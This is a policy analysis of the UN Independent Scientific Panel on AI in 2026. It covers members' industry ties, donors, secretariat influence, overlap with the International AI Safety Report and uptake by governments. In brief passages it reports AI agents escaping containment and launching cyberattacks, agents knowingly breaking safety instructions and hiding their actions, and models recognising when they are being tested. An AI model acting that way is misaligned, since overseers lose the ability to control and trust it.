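Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya, and Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind. Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is the chief scientist of Salesforce. Judging by the members' United Nations biographies, none of them works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

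At least 11 members have some commercial tie listed in those biographies. Besides the four, Román Orús, Awa Bousso Dramé and Andrei Neznamov also have their main posts at companies. Tuka Alhanai is a founding partner of Ghamut, an AI services firm. Vukosi Marivate co-founded the start-up Lelapa AI, Piotr Sankowski co-founded MIM Solutions, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud before he took over Zhejiang Lab. These ties vary greatly in importance. Meta develops general-purpose models that new rules could restrict, while a small consultancy has much less to gain or lose from a UN report.

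Biographies of two or three lines are a poor substitute for declarations of interest because they do not show whether the founders still own shares, who pays for a professor's laboratory, or which members earn consulting fees.

The case for including company researchers is that they know the newest systems, which their employers build and test before anyone else sees them. Savarese specialises in AI agents and Nickel in alignment, both central to the Panel's work. The *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, issued in January 2026 by the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of the world's science academies, supports this view. It says that a post that looks like a conflict may bring a study panel "much needed insights and expertise", so it calls for each case to be judged separately instead of by fixed rules.

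The benefit of having company employees on the Panel is limited. The Panel reviews existing research, most of which outsiders can also read, and company employees are rarely free to share unpublished results. They mainly add judgement about which published results to trust, and the Panel could get much of that by consulting them informally, without giving them a say in the findings.

The 2025 Oxford *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would in effect have limited people with industry ties to 15% to 20% of each working group. The actual Panel has a similar proportion, with seven of its 40 members (17.5%) holding their main posts at companies. But the Oxford plan would have kept such people off the committee writing the annual report, whereas on the Panel they share in every decision about the text.

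Removing the company employees would not remove the industry's influence. Oweke argues that company funding skews AI research towards commercial uses and away from effects on society. He adds that some of the four American employers have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. If a company never funds a study, or withholds the results, the Panel cannot review it, whoever its members are.

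### The donors

In the July report, the Panel's secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for "financial and in-kind contributions". The fund is part of the philanthropy of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. According to the report, the Panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities" without these donors.

The Panel depends on donors to pay for travel. The Secretariat assumed from the start that they would, so the Panel could lose a meeting if a single donor stopped paying.

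Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, pointed out that the acknowledgement gives no amounts, no division between money and help in kind, and no conditions. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the Omidyar fund paid for a few flights or for most of a retreat. A list of names is about the least that could meet the resolution's requirement that contributions be public.

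The conditions attached to a grant matter more than the amount. A donor that contributes to general travel costs gains little control, but one that funds a thematic brief on a subject of its choice would influence what the Panel studies, even if it never saw a draft.

Tucker and colleagues also found the list of donors awkward for a body that warns about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries and firms. Three high-income governments and the Omidyar Network, a fund "rooted in technology-sector wealth", were funding the Panel. The Omidyar Network has also given money to Tech Policy Press, which still published their criticism and disclosed the grant in a note below the article.

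Fundraising can also complicate the Panel's relations with states. Bengio made his June appeal for money at the same meeting where delegates questioned him about the Panel's independence. A wider group of donors would make the Panel less dependent on any one of them, but most of the governments that can easily afford to give have AI industries or AI policies of their own.

### The Byline Times investigation

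On 25 September 2026, four days after the Panel published its brief on the OpenAI incident, the British news outlet Byline Times reported that the Panel had "close ties to donors who financed the AI giants they have assessed" (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*). The full headline names the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic.

This would be an indirect conflict of interest. A donor who owns part of an AI company gains when its value rises, and what governments believe about the company's safety can affect that value. However, "financed" could also include gifts, because OpenAI began as a non-profit and some early supporters gave it money without receiving shares. A past gift might make a donor sympathetic to a company, but the donor does not profit from it when the company does well.

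It is also unclear which way such a tie would push the Panel. Someone with a stake in Anthropic might welcome a critical brief about OpenAI, but probably not if they also had a stake in OpenAI.

The headline also leaves unclear what the UN conceded. Ahmed says the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest, but puts only the word "Conflicts" in quotation marks. An official may have admitted that a particular member or donor had a conflict, or may only have said that the Panel had a procedure for dealing with conflicts. The headline does not establish that the UN accepted the investigation's conclusions, let alone that a donor had influenced a finding.

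### The secretariat's place in the UN

States also wanted to protect the Panel from the UN itself. Oweke describes UN bodies with clashing mandates on AI that compete for a shrinking pool of donations and lobby governments to strengthen their own roles. Negotiators therefore wanted UN staff to handle administration and logistics but stay out of the content of the Panel's work. They were unwilling to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which brings together UN bodies working in the field.

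The secretariat has the wider expertise that states had asked for, but the office they had been wary of is in charge of it. Amandeep Gill, who heads the office, coordinates the secretariat, and the United Nations report lists eight of his staff, who handle coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. The nine rapporteurs and three drafting staff came from six other UN bodies, including UNESCO and the human rights office.

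The formal separation between staff and scientists is clear. The United Nations states in its FAQ that the secretariat "does not direct the Panel's scientific work" and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. The drafting staff answered to the Panel on content but had to share their work with the rest of the secretariat. Gill's office could therefore probably read drafts before publication, though this does not mean it could change them.

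The office still has an interest in the subject, because its role is likely to grow if states decide that AI needs more attention from the UN. This makes the July report's favourable mention of a UN-based platform for talks on AI even more awkward. A sceptical government would notice that this view served the office's interests, although the members may well have reached it on their own and there is no sign that staff suggested it.

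The office may have more influence over publicity than over findings. All three communications staff listed in the July report work for it, and the Panel's September press release used stronger, less careful language than the brief it announced. Many officials will read only the press release. However, the Co-Chairs may have wanted the stronger language.

The UN also works with AI companies in other ways. On the day the July report appeared, Common Dreams, citing Axios, reported that the UN and its telecommunication agency, the ITU, were setting up an AI for Good Global Commission. Its co-chairs would be Paul Kagame, Rwanda's president, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, where Savarese works. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the members. The commission is separate from the Panel, but the ITU helped review candidates for the Panel and supplied two of its rapporteurs.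 The same agency was therefore supporting an independent assessment of AI while inviting the industry's leaders to join a commission.

### What members must disclose

The United Nations says the resolution requires disclosure of all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. When the EU asked in June how this worked in practice, Ressa said that disclosure was continuous, confidentiality arrangements were in place, and access to documents and meetings was strictly limited. She said members raised any concern about undue influence openly, but "among the panel".

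Members are also "experts on mission", a legal status for people who work for the UN without being its employees. Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, according to the United Nations report. This promise deals with only part of the problem, because a researcher who owns shares in an AI company doesn't need instructions to know which findings would reduce the value of those shares.

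The resolution does not assign anyone to read the declarations or decide when a member should withdraw from a discussion. The Panel's members therefore have to write their own conflict-of-interest rules.

They had published little about those rules by the summer. In July the Panel's website had sections for the report, the members, a timeline, an FAQ and other resources, but none for declarations or rules of procedure. On 6 October Tucker and colleagues still listed the Panel's "structural opacity" as one of their four main concerns.

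An announcement by Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded, shows why published rules would help. After the July launch, Mila said that "several members of the Mila community" had contributed to the report. They may have been other Panel members with links to Mila, or researchers who helped Bengio. The report's list of supporting staff gives only UN affiliations. There may be a simple explanation, but the EU had asked two weeks earlier how the Panel would keep members' institutions out of its deliberations.

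Tucker and colleagues compared the Panel with three international bodies that also rely on outside experts. The table shows their descriptions of those bodies alongside what was public about the Panel in July.

| Body | How it handles experts' interests |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the EU | Publishes individual members' disclosure forms in a searchable database |
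| World Health Organization | Discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports |
| IPCC | Collects confidential declarations, which a standing committee reviews |
| AI Panel | Requires disclosure; had published no individual declarations and named no committee to review them |

They want the Panel to publish itemised declarations, as the medicines agency does. The agency's standard is demanding because its experts help decide whether a company may sell a drug, so firms gain or lose directly from their advice. The Panel's findings have no such immediate effect.

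The IPCC is a more modest comparison and a harder one for the Panel to dismiss. Like the Panel, it keeps its experts' declarations private, but it has a committee whose job is to read them.

The InterAcademy Partnership uses a checklist to ask whether a candidate, or an organisation where the candidate holds a position, could profit from a study's conclusions. Employees of Google, Meta and Microsoft would have to answer yes about their employers. Under the partnership's policy, that answer leads to a closer look but does not rule the candidate out.

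Prospective members of the partnership's panels also sign a statement that they have no unacceptable conflicts. The statement leaves out bias, which the partnership considers too subjective for it to judge. This omission matters because scientists can be as attached to a theory as to an investment. The sources for the Panel's July report include work by Bengio, Schölkopf, Qinghua Lu and Sonia Livingstone, all Panel members. Leading experts can hardly avoid citing themselves, but a financial disclosure form would not reveal this kind of interest.

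### Whether a conflict changed a finding

A conflict of interest gives someone a reason to be partial, but it does not show that they acted on it. To prove that a tie changed a finding, an investigator would need something like two drafts, the second weaker than the first, and a record of who asked for the change. Neither Oweke nor Tucker and colleagues offer such evidence. The July critics wrote that the missing disclosures were "not evidence of capture".

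The Panel has also published findings critical of AI companies. In July it criticised the concentration of power in a few private firms. In September it criticised OpenAI's poor cybersecurity and the training methods used across the industry. Current methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do, according to the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*.

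In October, Tucker and colleagues argued that stories about uncontrollable agents "hype the models" and distract from the companies' legal responsibility. If they are right, even a stern warning can benefit the industry, so a critical tone would not show that the Panel is independent of companies.

Three Panel members worked for companies with a commercial interest in how the September brief described OpenAI's failure. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, while Google and Meta compete with it, so their interests conflicted. These interests may have balanced one another, or the members may have ignored them. With a published rule on withdrawal, readers could at least have seen whether any of the three should have stood aside.

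The July report contains two claims that each came from a member's employer: Google's figure for AI-written code and the accuracy of a health tool linked to Sber. Their inclusion does not show that those members added them. Keeping drafts confidential protects members from lobbying while they write, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to check afterwards how such claims got in. The Panel could release its drafts once a report is finished.

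### The remedies on offer

In their July article, Tucker and colleagues, including Virginia Dignum, proposed five changes. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so she has a professional stake in how it turns out. The article discloses this.

The Panel could make three of the changes on its own. It could publish its method, show where members disagree, and keep public records of its deliberations, with summaries of meetings and replies to experts' comments. Members from countries with repressive governments might speak less freely if officials at home could read what they had said, but leaving names out of the summaries would reduce this risk.

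The fourth proposal is to publish every member's interests and every donor's contribution, with amounts and conditions, and to set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest. The committee would apply rules on when members must withdraw and check the balance of each writing team. A member could withdraw from part of the work and stay on the Panel, so Barral, for instance, could help to assess medical AI in general but take no part in a passage about a Google product. If each of the 40 members joins only one of the seven working groups, the groups will average fewer than six people. A group that lost two might lack the knowledge to finish a section, so the rules could let members who withdraw answer questions without drafting or approving the text.

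The fifth concerns the Panel's structure. Tucker and colleagues want donations to go into a common pool, so that no government's money pays for a particular output. This would stop donors from choosing topics, but the Panel would still be vulnerable if only four donors contributed. They also want a firewall between the Panel's scientific work and its secretariat in Gill's office. Moving the secretariat elsewhere in the UN would not be enough, since any other host would also have its own mandate and need donations. A simpler step would be to make the people who write the press releases answer to the Panel on content, as the drafting staff do.

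## What the Panel adds to the International AI Safety Report

Governments already had an international scientific assessment of AI when the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members on 12 February 2026. Yoshua Bengio had released the second edition of the International AI Safety Report nine days earlier. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of tasks, such as those behind chatbots.

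In its FAQ, the United Nations claims that the Panel fills "a specific gap that no existing body currently addresses". It contrasts the Panel with "one-off reports" and does not mention the Safety Report, which is a series.

### From Bletchley to a second edition

The Safety Report began at the UK's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 30 nations agreed to build a shared understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI. The British government commissioned Bengio to lead the work and housed the secretariat in its own AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Britain promised to run the secretariat until governments agreed on "a suitable long-term international home".

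An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out in May 2024, and the first full edition on 29 January 2025, in time for the Paris summit. Two short updates followed that autumn. The October update covered capabilities, and *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), published in November, covered safeguards and risk management. The second edition appeared on 3 February 2026, shortly before India's AI summit.

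More than 30 people wrote the report's second edition, most of them at universities and research institutes. None lists an AI developer as an employer. An advisory panel comments on drafts. It has one member each from 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN, and Bengio and colleagues describe its role as "technical feedback only". Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also reviewed the text, as did about 30 civil-society groups. Bengio has final responsibility for the report.

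### American support, given and withdrawn

The United States backed the first edition but not the second. The first came out nine days after President Trump took office, so the Biden administration presumably decided to take part. In July 2025 the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* still listed Abby Warren, a lawyer at the US Commerce Department, among its advisers. The February 2026 edition lists no American nominee. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department did not respond when a journalist asked why.

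The withdrawal was largely symbolic, since the advisers do not endorse any policy and the writers control the text. But it helps to interpret the vote nine days later. When Lauren Lovelace objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", she left open the possibility that her government would accept a similar body outside the UN. The Safety Report is produced outside the UN and run by a close American ally, and the United States had just declined to support it.

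China and the UN both nominate advisers to the Safety Report, which may have counted against it with the United States, as may its subject. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the American delegation objected to references to existential risk and to a role for the UN, according to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*.

### How the two assessments differ

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
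|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at the Bletchley summit | The General Assembly, where all 193 states have a vote |
| Scope | "Emerging risks" of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI |
| Authors | A chair and a writing team of more than 30 | 40 members with two Co-Chairs |
| Final say over the text | The chair | The members, by broad consensus |
| Governments' part | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members; do not comment on drafts |
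| Outside review | Experts, companies and civil society | None mentioned in the first report |
| Money and staff | UK government, with staff from Mila | UN staff, three governments and the Omidyar Network Fund |
| Frequency | Editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two updates between them | One report a year, plus thematic briefs |
| Main audience | Governments in the AI summit process | All UN member states, through the Global Dialogue |
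| Size of the 2026 report | 220 pages, 1,451 references | 58 pages, 386 references |

Officially, neither body makes policy recommendations. They differ most in scope, and this difference grew in 2026, when Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment from the second edition of the Safety Report, partly to complement the UN Panel.

The Panel had no members at that point, so it could not have agreed to take over the subjects. In July it covered bias and privacy, and the environment in less detail, but mentioned copyright only in passing. Governments that want an international survey of the evidence on AI and copyright therefore lost one in February and still have no replacement.

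The Panel's work still overlaps heavily with the International AI Safety Report. In its July report, the Panel calls general-purpose systems "the main topic of this report", although its mandate covers every kind of civilian AI.

### The growth of capabilities

Both groups concluded that AI is improving quickly, and their figures are close when expressed in the same terms. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. That is at least a threefold increase, which implies a doubling time of about seven and a half months or less. The Panel reported a doubling time of four to seven months.

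Readers could still be confused, because the scale on the Panel's chart of task lengths runs to four hours. The chart shows tasks that agents complete about half the time, while the half-hour figure is for tasks they complete reliably. Neither report explains how its figure relates to the other's.

The two groups differ more about the future. In February, Bengio and colleagues considered three paths to 2030 plausible: progress could slow or stop, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically if AI starts to accelerate its own development. In July the Panel sketched a single path, which leads in the long term to "self-organizing and self-improving agents". It mentioned shortages of energy and data as possible obstacles, but did not describe a future in which progress stalls.

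The range of scenarios is more useful to a government that has to plan under uncertainty, but the Panel was more accurate about near-term progress. The Safety Report forecast that agents would handle programming tasks of several days by 2030 if the pace held, while the Panel expected this "soon". By December 2026, the best models were often finishing day-long tasks.

### The reliability of safeguards

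Both groups also concluded that safety testing is becoming less reliable, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Bengio and colleagues looked mainly at what companies do, and found that 12 had published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025. The number of companies with such plans more than doubled that year, but it remains uncertain how well the plans work, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. The Panel reached a similar conclusion about a wider range of measures, including laws.

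In February, Bengio said that AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. Five months later, the Panel made almost the same point its "central warning".

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The Panel cites the Safety Report in at least seven places, including to support its own claims that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill and that existing governance measures are fragmented and insufficient. Its bibliography lists the 2026 edition twice, as separate works. A minister who treats the two bodies' conclusions as independent may be counting the same review of the evidence twice.

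### Subjects that only one body covers well

Governments still need the Safety Report for information on biological weapons. It has seven pages on biological and chemical risks. Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. The Panel gave the subject little more than an entry in its list of evidence gaps. It wrote that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous agents, but that the extent of the danger is poorly understood. The ban on military subjects also limits what the Panel can cover on biological weapons.

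The Panel is more useful on everyday harms and on benefits. In February, the International AI Safety Report said that harms such as AI-generated intimate images were well documented but that systematic data on how common they are was limited. In July, the Panel gave some figures for children, including more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed in 2025. The charity's count does not show how common the abuse is, so the February caution still applies, but governments can use it as a minimum.

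The Panel also covers farming, schools and the languages that AI handles badly. The Safety Report acknowledges AI's benefits but concentrates on risks. An education ministry deciding whether to buy AI tutors would get more help from the Panel's account of the Turkish school experiment than from anything in the Safety Report's list of chapters.

### Bengio's two roles

Bengio brought the Panel his scientific reputation and experience of running an international assessment. He also brought a recent review of much of the research the Panel would cover, which must have helped a group with so little time to write its first report.

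Three members of the UN Panel also advised the Safety Report. Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee to the report's advisory panel, and Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were among its senior advisers. Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee on the Safety Report's list of advisers in July 2025.

These links save time, but they make it harder for either body to act as a check on the other. If the Safety Report misjudged a body of research, some of the people at the UN best placed to notice would have worked on the report or advised on it. Tucker and colleagues complained in July that the Panel's priorities matched the interests of its best-known members, and their complaint is stronger because one of those members leads both assessments. The Panel's choice of loss of control for its first thematic brief adds to the impression of a single research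 agenda, since the Safety Report already had eight pages on that subject.

Bengio is ultimately responsible for the whole Safety Report, but he has much less power at the UN, where he shares the chair with Maria Ressa and needs the broad agreement of 38 other members. Ressa's emphasis is also different. While Bengio warned of catastrophic harm in July, Ressa said that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits", Xinhua reported. Her point is about incentives, and it would hold even if every AI system obeyed its instructions.

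Another difficulty is that Bengio campaigns on the subject he assesses. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, published two days after the Panel's September brief, he told the Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat". His website summarises the speech with the words "We must act now." The Panel's brief was more cautious. Bengio is entitled to his opinion, but diplomats who heard the speech could easily have mistaken that opinion for the Panel's.

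Governments could reduce the problem by choosing someone else to chair the next Safety Report. When the first edition came out, the UK had confirmed Bengio as chair only for 2025. The Panel could also require its Co-Chairs to say when they are not speaking for it.

### Whether two assessments are worth the effort

The best argument for a second assessment is that the Safety Report leaves most governments out. Only three African states (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) nominate advisers to it. The Panel's members come from 37 countries, 17 of which, including Egypt, South Africa, Pakistan, Iran and Russia, did not nominate anyone to the 2026 Safety Report. Every UN member state can also question the Co-Chairs, while governments outside the summit process have no such opportunity with the Safety Report.

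The UN's advantage is more in participation than in access. Anyone can download the Safety Report, and the UK government published the first edition's executive summary in all six official UN languages, as the Panel does with its own summary.

Having two bodies also protects against the loss of either. The Safety Report depends on the British government's continued interest, and the Panel depends on a few donors and a vote in the Assembly.

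The main drawback of a second report is that it takes up the time of the few experts who can judge research on the newest models. It also gives officials two sets of figures to reconcile. In February, the International AI Safety Report put the number of people using leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more, and in July the Panel put the number of people using conversational AI at over a billion. Growth probably explains most of the gap.

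The two bodies also compete for status. The United Nations called the July report "the first global, independent scientific assessment" of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, which is true only if "opportunities" is essential to the description. In his foreword to the Safety Report, Bengio called it "the most rigorous assessment" available. Five months later, the Panel he co-chairs wrote that other assessments were valuable but limited by geography, sector or "lack of continuity".

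Outside experts have mostly proposed coordination rather than a merger. Chatham House wanted scientists and countries involved in several initiatives, such as the UK, to link those initiatives and prevent blind spots. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, complained that such efforts had been "largely moving in isolation". Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that includes AI companies, and co-led a session at the Geneva Dialogue. She wanted the Dialogue to produce a roadmap for connecting the Panel with the Safety Report, a similar report planned for the Global South, and the network of government institutes that test AI.

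A merger would give the Safety Report the international home that the UK promised to look for. But under the Panel's present mandate, the Safety Report would have to avoid military subjects, and it would probably lose the government reviewers and British staff who make it more thorough than the Panel's first report. A merger would also make American support even less likely.

Dividing the subjects would be easier. The Safety Report's second edition came out in February, and the Panel's next report is due in May 2027. If the Safety Report continues to come out each February, the Panel could rely on it for the technical risks of the newest models, flag any disagreements, and spend its time on jobs, schools, health and languages. Bengio and colleagues have already narrowed the Safety Report's scope with a similar division in mind. The Panel would have to narrow its scope too, but its September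 brief on loss of control suggests that its members may not want to.

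## Whether the Panel influences what governments do

No government has to act on a Panel report, or even read one. A finding influences a decision only if officials hear of it, believe it and do something they would not otherwise have done. Outsiders can easily check whether ministers mention the Panel in speeches, but they can rarely tell whether it changed anyone's mind. A minister can quote a report in support of a policy the cabinet adopted a year earlier.

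When the Co-Chairs met the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, several governments asked how the findings would reach decision-makers. The Group of 77 and China asked how the Panel expected its work to feed into UN negotiations, according to the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary* (2026). Canada asked the same about other international processes, and the EU asked which misuse of the findings would worry the Panel most. The Co-Chairs answered only in general terms, saying that governments would take up the evidence at the Global Dialogue in Geneva two and a half weeks later.

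### The Geneva Dialogue

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants at the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants, which may include people who registered but did not come. Even by the lower count, about 40 more countries attended the Dialogue than took part in the February vote on the Panel's members.

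The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave the Panel one hour, straight after the opening ceremony. Each delegate had a copy of the preliminary report on their chair. Bengio and Ressa spoke first, followed by one member from each of the seven working groups, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the session. No government asked a question during the hour.

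Bengio repeated that the report made no policy recommendations, then gave his own opinion that the world was on a "seriously dangerous" path and that member states "need to wake up". Ressa urged ministers to "argue with the evidence" but not to wait for certainty, and closed by asking them to act.

In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had warned against reducing the event to two days of scripted national statements. The organisers scheduled four thematic discussions, but much of the plenary time still went to prepared speeches. Individual countries had three minutes, or five for a head of state or government, and the microphones switched off automatically. The Group of 77's speaker ran out of time mid-sentence while discussing how the Panel should work with the rest of the UN.

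### Who cited the report, and for what

Five of the first 20 speakers in the governments' part of the plenary mentioned the Panel's work: Luxembourg, Lesotho, the Group of 77, Algeria and Spain. That is a modest share, given that the speakers had just heard the Panel's report presented. But the Panel had published the report only five days earlier, and many delegations had probably drafted their remarks by then.

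Two of the five were mainly being polite. Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, said the report would help leaders "make the right choices", without specifying which choices. Algeria's minister took note of it "with appreciation" but didn't discuss it further.

Lesotho's deputy prime minister cited a finding from the Panel's report, that AI's effects will depend on what governments choose to do as well as on the technology. She added that her country's AI policy was broadly in line with these priorities. Lesotho's policy dates from 2025, before the Panel had any members, so the report may have confirmed the policy but could not have shaped it.

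Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, said that AI's role in what people read, create and vote on would be the greatest battle "according to the panel". This sounds more like Ressa than the report. In June, speaking for herself, she told the Assembly that the world was in a "battle for facts". Officials without time to read the 58-page report may remember the Co-Chairs' speeches better than the text that 40 people agreed on.

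The Group of 77 made the most political use of the report. Its speaker said the Panel had confirmed, with scientific evidence, many concerns that developing countries had raised for years, above all the concentration of computing power, data and expertise. The bloc then argued that the findings justified moving on to "implementation", meaning capacity-building, finance and technology transfer. It had wanted all of these before the Panel existed. The report gave the bloc a better argument, which could help in a negotiation over money, but there is no sign that it changed the bloc's position.

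Counting citations can also miss uses of the report. Saudi Arabia's minister said two countries hold 90% of the world's computing power for AI. The Panel's estimates for the United States and China also add up to 90%, but the minister did not name a source and could have found the figure elsewhere.

A policy that matches one of the Panel's findings does little to prove that the Panel influenced it. Estonia's president described a national programme, AI Leap, that teaches pupils to use AI for learning instead of letting it think for them. This is close to what the Panel concluded about education, but Estonia was already running the programme when the report came out.

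A decision that changed after officials read the report would be more convincing evidence. For example, an education ministry might cancel an order for ordinary chatbots and buy tutoring software because of the Turkish school experiment, or a regulator might drop a test that the Panel had found unreliable. Five months is a short time to expect such changes, since most laws take longer to draft and the Panel has so far published only a preliminary survey and one brief.

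The Panel also has no staff to send to a ministry that wants help applying its findings, but UNESCO does. Its director-general told the Geneva meeting that the agency works with more than 80 countries on laws, institutions and skills for AI, and that over 50,000 civil servants and judicial staff have benefited from its training and tools. UNESCO already lends staff to the Panel's secretariat, so its training courses may bring the Panel's findings to governments more directly than the Dialogue does.

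### What the UN's leaders did with it

Guterres used the report more fully than any government did. He organised part of his Geneva speech around three warnings he credited to the Panel, about the speed of AI, the concentration of power over it, and damage to people's ability to tell what is true.

Guterres then made proposals of his own, including an AI Child Safety Pledge under which companies would not release a system that children can use unless it had child-specific testing and independent oversight. The Panel's findings on abuse images and chatbots support the pledge, but he did not say that the idea came from the Panel. He also promoted an initiative, launched about a week before the report, that asks AI companies to disclose the carbon, water and land footprint of their systems.

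The United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* records that another speaker, at a press event in Geneva, cited the Panel for the view that closing the gap between countries requires sustained investment in their capacity. The speaker called the Panel's report "final", although it was preliminary.

### What states disputed and what the summary kept

Governments in Geneva argued about what to do, and hardly at all about the Panel's evidence. Eswatini's prime minister said voluntary principles were not enough and asked for rules that people could audit and enforce. Cambodia wanted governance to enable AI's potential, "not constrain it". Portugal's minister thought governments should concentrate on using AI well themselves.

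They also disagreed about who should cooperate with whom. Estonia spoke of shared standards among "democratic partners". China called the UN the primary channel for AI governance and promoted its open-source models. Zambia, speaking for a group of states that campaigns for capacity-building, urged countries not to impose unilateral economic measures that break international law, probably a reference to American export controls. Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, pointed anyone who doubted the UN's mandate on AI to the Charter.

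More evidence would not settle most of these disputes. A government can accept every figure in the report and still prefer voluntary principles, or refuse to share technology with a rival.

Afterwards the Dialogue's Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary on their own authority. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas in which they saw governments and other participants starting to agree:

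- AI can do a great deal for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity, "not access alone".
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a "distinctive" place to work on it together.

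None of the four mentions the Panel. The phrase about access resembles the Panel's conclusion that having AI tools is not the same as benefiting from them, which two of its members had repeated on stage. But developing countries had long said the same. In June, before the Panel reported, leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had also agreed on a statement about protecting children online. According to Brookings, the statement's commitments included safety by design and chatbots that adapt to a child's age.

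More tellingly, the four areas refer to risks only in general terms and do not mention testing the most capable AI models or keeping control of them, even though the Panel had made weak safeguards its "central warning" and the Dialogue had devoted a session to safe and trustworthy AI. Governments did not reach agreement on the Panel's message about safeguards, while its message about inequality matched what most of them already wanted to say.

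### Bengio at the Security Council

On 23 September Bengio took that second message to the Security Council. Unlike the General Assembly, the 15-member Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member state. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto such a decision, so the Council will not impose rules on American AI companies against the US government's wishes.

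The Panel had published its brief on the OpenAI incident two days earlier, and Bengio opened his speech with AI agents that had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks. He then went much further than the brief. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) and Bengio's text of the speech together report that he called for governments to license the most advanced AI, as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and to require liability insurance. Developers would have to report security incidents and show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to release.

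The Panel had also looked to aviation and nuclear power for methods, but it presented those methods as options, whereas Bengio used the same comparison to support a recommendation. He never mentions the Panel in his text, which keeps his two roles separate, although nearly all his listeners must have known that he co-chairs it.

The speech shows influence that the mandate does not describe. Chairing the Panel adds to Bengio's standing, which he can use to argue for policies that the Panel may not propose. However, he was already famous and had warned governments about advanced AI for years before the UN appointed him, so the Council might well have invited him anyway. The Council also heard from the heads of AI laboratories, according to Stanciuc's headline, so if it ever acts on loss of control, it will be hard to tell whose evidence persuaded it.

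### The calls for international rules in November

Two prominent calls for international rules followed in late November. On 23 November, Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework within a year to manage AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). A week later, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" to keep humans in control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026). Britain will pursue it through its 2027 G20 presidency.

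The Panel is not allowed to recommend policies, so neither proposal can be its own, but it could have supplied the reasons for them. That is more likely in Guterres's case, since he has treated the Panel as one stage in a UN plan. In Geneva he said that the Panel would provide the evidence and the Dialogue must now provide direction. At the report's launch he had told governments that "we can no longer say we did not know", in remarks published by the United Nations (2026). But his requests for common safety standards also continue a campaign that began well before the Panel, since he first warned the Assembly about AI in 2017.

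Britain needed the Panel less because it has its own AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and it commissioned the International AI Safety Report. The Compact's subjects overlap with those of the Panel's September brief, which dealt with human control, incident reports and outside scrutiny. The brief came out ten weeks before Burnham's announcement, so it may have influenced the Compact, but British officials could have arrived at the same subjects from their own sources.

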